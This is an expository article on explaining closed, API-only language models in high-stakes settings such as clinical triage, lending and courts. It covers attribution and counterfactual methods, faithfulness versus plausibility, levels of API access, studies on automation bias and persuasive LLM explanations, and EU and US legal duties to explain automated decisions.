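# Explaining language models in safety-critical domains when only an API is available

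## What counts as an explanation, and what an API lets a user see

Large language models are programs that continue the text they are given. Companies sell many of the strongest as *closed models*, which means the company keeps the weights (the billions of numbers set in training) on its own machines, and customers send inputs and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). Suppose a clinic uses a closed model to sort patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine". A patient writes: "My left calf has been swollen since the weekend. Today I get out of breath on the stairs. I started a new contraceptive pill last month. Could you also renew my hay fever spray?" The model returns "urgent", and the nurse asks why.

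He could mean several things by that. He may want to know which parts of the message mattered, such as the stairs or the pill. An *attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it affected the output. He may want to know what would have changed the answer, which calls for a *counterfactual explanation*, such as "without the breathlessness, the model would have returned 'routine'". He may be asking what happened inside the model, meaning the computation that led from the message to the answer. Or he may only want to know whether the answer is right and this patient really needs a call before lunch.

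An answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. If either the swollen calf or the breathlessness alone would lead the model to answer "urgent", both matter, but deleting just one of them doesn't change the answer. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment is correct, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgment. If the model correctly flagged this patient only because the message contained the word "today", an accurate explanation would reveal that the model had a bad reason for its answer.

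To find out whether answers are right, someone has to compare them with doctors' judgments over many cases. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged each message without seeing any model's output, and this process identified a hazard in 165 of them. GPT-5.5 caught the most hazards of the three general-purpose language models in the study, flagging 53 of the 165, but it also flagged 252 harmless messages. No tool or combination of tools came near the accuracy the team had set as the minimum for working without a doctor. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are dated, but they still illustrate the limits of such a comparison. They measure how often GPT-5.5 was wrong but don't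 explain why it missed the other 112 hazards.

The clinic's tool is *safety-critical* because its failure can injure or kill someone. Engineers often define the term more broadly. In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight (2002) included systems whose failure could cause substantial economic loss or extensive environmental damage, and argued that software that only handles information can also qualify. One of Knight's examples, similar to the clinic's case, is London's ambulance service, which switched to computer-aided dispatch all at once in October 1992. As demand rose during the day, the system more or less stopped working and ambulances went out late. Knight saw good reason to think that people died or were harmed as a result. *High-stakes* is a broader term that also covers decisions that can cost someone a loan, a job or their liberty. Phillips and colleagues mention loan applications and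 jail sentences alongside medical diagnosis.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of one output is *local*, and an explanation of how a model behaves in general is *global*. The two can conflict. For example, mentions of chest pain may make "urgent" more likely across thousands of messages, while the phrase "no chest pain" makes it less likely in one of them. The nurse wants a local explanation, but the manager deciding whether to renew the contract probably wants a global one.

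Some systems have their explanation *built in*. If the clinic used a paper scorecard that gave two points for breathlessness and one for a swollen leg, and marked a patient "urgent" at three, the card would be both the method and the explanation. Phillips and colleagues call such systems self-interpretable and give decision trees and regression models as the common cases. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate procedure after the system has answered. LIME, which is widely used, queries a model on many variations of one input and fits a simple formula to the results. That formula can match the model's output on every variation of the patient's message and still bear little resemblance to what the model computed.

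However, an explanation described as "built in" may not show how the model actually works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified. Their example is attention, the numbers inside a language model that govern how much each word draws on the others. Researchers had treated attention as a ready-made explanation until later experiments cast doubt on whether it reflected the model's reasoning.

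A *model-agnostic* method needs only inputs and outputs. Deleting the sentence about the stairs and asking again works the same way on any company's model. A *model-specific* method depends on a particular model's design. In *Usable XAI*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point to decomposition methods, which work backwards through a model's layers and divide the output score among the words of the input. The rules for dividing the score must be tailored to each design, and the LLaMA and GPT families differ in relevant ways, such as how they represent word order. Not all post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, since decomposition is post-hoc but requires access to the model's internals.

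An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Suppose someone tells the nurse that the model returned "urgent" because breathlessness with a swollen calf suggests a blood clot. The nurse believes this because he would reason the same way. If the output depended mostly on the word "today", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences, as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

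Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system whose explanations are useful but unfaithful. It highlights the words supposedly responsible for each answer, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People do better with this system than without it because the odd highlights alert them to errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human opinion kept entirely out of tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, since explaining involves simplifying, and they ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. This has proved hard, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*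 (2026), a thesis, still treats it as an open problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

### How a model arrives at a word

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It converts the clinic's instructions and the patient's message into tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these through a stack of layers that repeatedly combine them with the weights. The intermediate results are the model's *activations*. At the end, every token in the vocabulary gets a score, and a standard formula (softmax) converts the scores into probabilities:

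P(t) = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

The choice of each token usually involves chance. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* describes a "temperature" setting that makes the output more or less random. It also describes a setting meant to make repeated requests give the same result, though "determinism is not guaranteed". So the nurse might resubmit the same message and get "routine" instead of "urgent", which would not show that the case had changed. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, which OpenAI counts separately from the visible output. The model may therefore have produced many words before "urgent", even if that is the first word the clinic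 sees.

### The ladder of access

Users see different amounts of this process depending on the API. Access can be divided into four levels: text only, a few log-probabilities, all the output probabilities, and the weights and activations. Each level includes the ones before it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, points out that anyone who has the weights can calculate the log-probabilities, but not the other way round. It compares an auditor who can only send queries to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component.

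Researchers more often distinguish between black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define grey-box access differently, so it is safer to state what the user can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define it as limited information from inside the model, such as sampling probabilities or a few activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use the term for an organisation that holds the records of its own deployment, such as logs, instructions to the model and stored documents, but nothing from inside the model. A clinic that keeps logs and receives only text from the model would have black-box access under the first definition and grey-box access under the second.

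With **text-only** access, the clinic sees only the word "urgent". This is enough for methods that change the input and observe the output, including attribution and counterfactual search. It also allows global testing with batches of purpose-built messages, and asking the model to explain itself. To measure a change in the output, the user needs a *scalarizer*, a function that turns the answer into a number, such as 1 for "urgent" and 0 for "routine", or the share of "urgent" answers in twenty repeats. With single answers, a deletion that nearly changes the answer to "routine" gets the same score as one that has no effect.

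Basu and colleagues set up the language models to return a yes-or-no flag, which left no score whose threshold they could adjust. They therefore could not trace how many more hazards the language models would catch if the clinic accepted more false alarms, as they could for several of the simpler classifiers in the study. Attribution from text alone is also difficult to find in existing work. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem largely unexplored. Its method collects a model's responses, trains a second network to score how well prompt sentences and response sentences fit together, and uses those scores to train a small tool that estimates which prompt sentences influenced a given sentence of the answer.

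**A few log-probabilities.** Some APIs will also return the likeliest tokens at each position with the logarithm of each one's probability. OpenAI allows up to 20 tokens per position, though support varies by model and some providers return none. The logarithm is useful for a reason that Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, spell out. Taking logs of the formula above gives log P(t) = sₜ − C, where C is the log of the sum and is the same for every token. Subtract one log-probability from another and C disappears:

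log P(urgent) − log P(routine) = s(urgent) − s(routine)

The result is the *log-odds*, which is the exact gap between two internal scores, so the user learns the gap without seeing either score. A gap of 1.6 makes "urgent" about five times as probable as "routine".

In leave-one-out attribution, the user deletes one sentence, resubmits the message, and records how far the log-odds move. This can reveal shifts too small to flip the answer. Chlenski and colleagues describe the result as the causal effect of changing the input, not a complete account of the mechanism. The method also requires both answer words to appear among the few that the API returns, which is likely when the model must choose between fixed labels and much less likely in free text. If the model has reasoned at length before answering, the reasoning may already have settled the answer, so that "urgent" gets a probability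 close to 1 even if the case was finely balanced at the start.

**All output probabilities.** With the whole distribution there are no missing words. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) assumes something close to this for classification: an interface that returns a probability for every label and conceals everything else. The families of method are the same as before, so for a two-label task like the clinic's the gain is modest. It is larger for long answers. Wu and colleagues describe treating a generated text as a sequence of word-level choices, each with its own probability. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole text y given the input x:

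P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × …

Suppose the model had written two sentences of advice instead of a label. If the interface can score text that the user supplies, the user could check how probable the same advice would have been if the patient had never mentioned the stairs. If the interface returns only the top 20 tokens, some words of the original advice might well drop off the list.

**Weights and activations.** With this access, researchers can use the model-specific methods. They can compute *gradients*, which measure how much the output would shift for a tiny change in each number of the input. They can apply decomposition, or copy activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes accordingly (activation patching). They can also try to trace a circuit, the chain of internal steps that leads from a prompt to a response. No lower rung gives direct access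 to what happened inside the model while it processed the patient's message. A provider can allow these analyses without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which outsiders run whatever analyses they like on the provider's servers but cannot copy the model.

Even so, a complete record of the activations is a very large collection of numbers, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the complexity of these networks makes them hard to use. Someone still has to turn the numbers into a statement the nurse could understand, and that statement can be unfaithful too. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to it as to any explanation made without access to the model's internals.

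## What explanations are meant to achieve in high-stakes work, and whether they do

The nurse had to decide whether to act on the model's answer of "urgent", so he asked why the model had returned it. Other people may question the same tool for other reasons. A patient may want to challenge an answer, the clinic's software team may be looking for faults, a coroner may need to find out how someone died, and a regulator may want to check the tool without relying on the company that sells it. An explanation that helps one of them may be no use to the others.

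### Five purposes

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it depended on in their own case. Suppose a lender refuses a loan and tells the applicant that her income was too low. She sends payslips showing a higher income and is refused again, because the model's output depended mostly on her address. The explanation was plausible, but it led her to contest the wrong factor. She needed to know which factors affected the decision and what information the lender had entered about her, in case any of it was wrong. Ideally, she would also have learned what change would have got her the loan.

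The nurse has one output and has to decide whether to follow it. He needs an explanation that tends to look different when the answer is wrong, as the highlights did in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, so faithfulness matters less here than one might expect. A claim he can check would be enough. If the explanation is that the patient gets breathless on the stairs, he can read her message to see whether she wrote that. Plausibility alone won't help him, because a language model can write a fluent case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

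Developers and trial teams want to find faults, such as a model that relies on something irrelevant. They need to see which factors affected the output across many cases, including those no doctor would consider, because an explanation that always matched doctors' expectations would hide such faults. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that finding a clinically absurd factor can lead a developer to drop a model before anyone pays for a trial.

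Even a faithful explanation may not show whether a model is wrong to rely on a surprising factor. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking was correct under normal care, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed the least care could have killed people.

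After a death, an investigator has to reconstruct a single event. Suppose the model returned "routine" for a patient with a blood clot, nobody called her, and she died. The investigator needs the exact message, the clinic's instructions to the model, the model's version and settings, and a record of what the nurse saw and did. An explanation made by running the message again may describe the new run rather than the original. A plausible explanation can end the inquiry before anyone has found the cause. If the tool showed the nurse an explanation, the investigator needs that text too, even if it was unfaithful, because it may be why the nurse didn't call.

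The nurse's own check may also have been of little use. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises an article in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that human review of medical AI often becomes cursory approval. They blame time pressure, institutional constraints and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

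Finally, a regulator or a hospital's purchasing team may want to check the whole system from outside. They need evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's word, such as results on cases the provider didn't choose, with separate figures for different groups of patients. They should be able to produce or repeat any explanations themselves. A plausible explanation from the provider is weak evidence, because the provider wants to pass. Basu and colleagues' comparison of models with physicians was an outside check of this kind, and it didn't require any explanations.

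### Could tested reliability replace explanation?

If outsiders can measure how often a tool is right, perhaps nobody needs it explained. Doctors have often used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much of the breast as possible made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can follow the reasoning, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result.

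Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a system's output once the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. Holm quotes *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), in which Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call for rigorous testing on many different populations, with proof that patients do better. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues' position is that explanations can help people study a model in general but not decide about one patient.

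Explaining single outputs draws two objections. First, a heat map on a chest scan can mark the region that mattered without showing why it mattered. The doctor has to guess, and people tend to assume the reason was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Second, the explanation may be unfaithful to how the model produced the output. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues warn that this gives people "ersatz understanding", the false belief that they understand the model better.

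Cinà and colleagues answer that the heat-map problem mostly concerns images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas a blood glucose value in a health record has a clear meaning to a doctor. A patient's message is more like the health record in this respect. The nurse can read the sentence about the stairs and see why it might matter, although he still can't tell how it affected the model's output.

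They also think the comparison with drugs is misleading. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because whoever uses a complex device needs to know how it can fail. This seems right, but it is a better argument for teaching staff about a tool's general weaknesses than for explaining each output. They add that hospitals can both test a system and explain it. Trials are slow and expensive and often recruit unrepresentative patients, so explanations that expose a bad model early can prevent a wasted trial.

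Holm's argument concerns decisions that doctor and patient make together. In a case he takes from Bjerring and Busch, a system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Knowing that the system is usually right doesn't help her weigh that operation against the alternatives, and Holm concludes that she and her doctor need to know why the system recommends it. But much of what she needs could come from evidence about the treatments, without any explanation of the model.

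The more serious problem for the Validation View is that average accuracy doesn't show whether the tool is wrong in a particular case. If the clinic's tool is right nine times in ten, the nurse can expect about ten wrong answers in every hundred messages, but he doesn't know which ten. Doctors face the same uncertainty with drugs, but they can often watch how a patient responds and change the prescription. If the tool misses a blood clot, the nurse may not find out until the patient collapses.

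An explanation helps with this only if convincing explanations are more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

The nurse starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the answer is right. If 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers come with a convincing explanation, the odds stay at 9 to 1, however reassured he feels. If only 47.5% of wrong answers come with one, a convincing explanation doubles the odds to 18 to 1. An unconvincing explanation would then mean that the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and he should read the message very carefully.

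### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Explanations would have to overcome a strong tendency to accept the machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

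Before the debate was mostly about language models, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a biased model. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The difference between those two drops was not statistically significant.

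Those explanations openly marked irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A developer looking for faults could have used that information, but the clinicians saw it too and their accuracy still didn't recover. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and highlighted patches on an X-ray are harder to interpret than sentences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an explanation good enough to reveal a fault will also protect the person using the tool.

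Later work on images has also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. The improvement from adding the map was not significant.

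Explanations in words might do better, since people can argue with them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict, for 20 cases each, whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also read its explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

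The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read the neutral version followed the prediction more often than those who saw the prediction alone. Much of this increase seems to have come from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, although that finding is from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. The extremely persuasive version slowed people down and didn't raise reliance in the same way, perhaps because they could tell it was written to persuade them.

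In these tasks, people could form their own view from the facts on the screen. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted to know what happens when people can't check the answer. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and showed each person eight answers to hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and half of them were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. The figures for wrong answers in this table follow from the published accuracy figures:

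| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade without informing. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5, so they carried some information. The full reasoning text led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments did.

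None of the formats did much to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a person's acceptance of an answer multiplied the odds that it was right by about 1.1 if they had seen only the answer, about 1.3 with a one-sided argument, and about 1.4 with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments. Each group had only about a hundred right answers and a hundred wrong ones, so chance could account for many of these differences.

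Even so, people were least likely to accept wrong answers when shown two-sided arguments, which matters most where false reassurance can be fatal. Customers of closed models can also get these arguments by asking any model to argue both sides. They usually can't see the full reasoning text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them what appear to be summaries, and in this experiment summaries did worse than the full text.

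The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The team thinks the reasoning helped radiologists decide when to trust the advice.

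Some of the gain may have come from better advice, because the prompts changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was not significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference, so the non-significant result doesn't refute their account.

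When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time if they saw little or no explanation. So the reasoning doesn't seem to have made them better at catching GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did much worse, following a wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Listing alternatives is evidently different from arguing against the top suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five options makes doctors less likely to think of others.

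Trusting a model too little can also harm patients. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so its users evidently didn't benefit from much of what it got right. If an explanation persuades doctors to accept more correct advice, it may improve care even if it doesn't help them spot errors. But the remaining errors will then be harder to catch, because doctors will have got used to agreeing with the model.

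For deciding whether to rely on one answer, a confidence estimate may help as much as an explanation. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when they read its explanation and 37.5% when they saw its estimate of how likely it was to be right. Cohen and colleagues warned of a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of their paper. In the August 2026 revision, the differences between the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and they now conclude that no single kind works for every task. Marusich and colleagues also point to earlier work, partly their own, in which information about a model's uncertainty improved people's decisions. A confidence estimate has to match how often the model is actually right, and it gives someone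 who wants to contest a decision no reasoning to dispute.

### Trust in AI-assisted court rulings

A persuasive explanation can harm people who could contest a decision, because those who find the explanation satisfying may not appeal. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

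On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanation and trust to a feeling that the court had shown respect.

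The reported results don't show whether this trust was deserved. Deserved trust would rise for sound rulings and fall for unsound ones, and none of the results compare the two. A general account of how the AI worked reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation itself, although it contains little that would help someone judge their own case. This suggests that participants weren't judging whether the ruling was sound. Courts have good reason to treat people with respect, but when a ruling is wrong, an explanation that discourages an appeal also makes the mistake less likely to be corrected.

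AI-assisted rulings can go wrong. PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be "Talked Into" Verdicts* (2026) describes experiments in which two AI models argued opposite sides of real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, and a third acted as judge. The researchers found that changing which models argued measurably swayed every model they tested as a judge. Judges should be open to argument, but a litigant shouldn't lose because the other side had the better model.

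A human judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sermig's *Your Honor* describes a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of US judges who received a computer-generated score for each defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a court date. The results contradicted the hope that the scores would make decisions more accurate and consistent.

Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of existing evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases went through them. A better experiment on trust would mix sound rulings with unsound ones and measure whether explanations make people more likely to appeal the unsound ones.

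## What the law requires, and who must supply the explanation

A lender that refuses someone a loan often has a legal duty to explain why. The duty usually falls on the lender because it made the decision, even if the answer came from another company's model. European and American rules differ on what the explanation must contain, and some of the European rules don't apply yet.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

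The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. If a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, Article 15(1)(h) lets that person ask the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use their personal data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own result or only a general description of the system.

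The EU's highest court settled much of the argument in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

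In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, and the complexity of the calculation did not relieve the agency of its duty to explain. The agency couldn't meet that duty by handing over a formula or describing every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. If it had produced two conflicting results, it would have to explain the difference.

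The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so an explanation that was merely plausible would not comply.

The Court also suggested that, in a case like hers, a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation as sufficient, meaning one that shows how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This would help users of closed models, who can produce such an explanation through the API. But the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says only that it "could in particular be appropriate", and the national court still has to decide whether the explanation describes what really happened.

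Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. A controller that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR's rules on decisions made by machine alone can still apply when an employee approves whatever the computer recommends. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes an earlier ruling by the same court about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

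### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive sets a lower threshold. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask for a review.

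EU governments had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the national laws that put this directive into effect, and must apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Courts have therefore had almost no time to decide what "logic" means here. Górski lists possible meanings, from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full mathematical description of how the model turned the borrower's data into a result.

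The AI Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for particular uses such as recruitment and exam scoring (Annex III). The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as another such use.

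Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and overrule the system.

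Unlike those two articles, Article 86 gives rights directly to people affected by a decision, such as a refused borrower. It applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. People who consider that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Critical infrastructure is exempt, as are medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I. However, Annex III lists emergency patient triage, which might cover a tool like the clinic's.

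Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, along with most other duties for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Raposo (2026), a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has given itself more time without fixing those demands.

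Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. It isn't in the postponed part of the Act, and according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, duties that the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates. A deployer could still argue that the article has no effect yet, because the EU postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

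The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that introduces its tool in 2027 and makes no significant design changes might therefore avoid Article 86 for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

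This dispute hardly matters for most consumer loans. The right exists under Article 86(3) only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that people refused consumer credit must rely on Article 18(8) of the credit directive. That seems right for an ordinary car loan, but the directive protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a van for work. She may still need Article 86 if an employee influenced the decision enough to keep it outside the GDPR.

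### The United States

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal standards or say that she didn't reach a qualifying score.

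The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, though the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough, which is much less than CK was entitled to.

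The commentary also describes how to choose the reasons when a lender uses a points system. One method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. A language model doesn't award separate points for pay and missed payments, so a lender using one has to estimate how much each factor mattered. Regulation B accepts other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but this is hard to show without the points.

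In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI. It told lenders that a model's complexity didn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that they couldn't just tick the closest item on a sample form. In the first circular, it also warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with some models.

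The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed the regulator's stated interpretation but left the Act and Regulation B in place. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still risks breaking the law, so it needs some way to check them.

States can add their own duties. A 2024 Colorado law would have required deployers to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how an AI system had contributed to it, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect. A newer act, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027.

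### Medicine and aviation

In medicine, an explanation can determine how strictly the law regulates a product. Under a 2016 amendment to US federal law, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. To qualify, a company that sells a clinic a triage tool would have to give the nurse enough information to judge its advice independently, even if the tool runs on a model whose weights the company has never seen. The rule doesn't give patients a right to an explanation.

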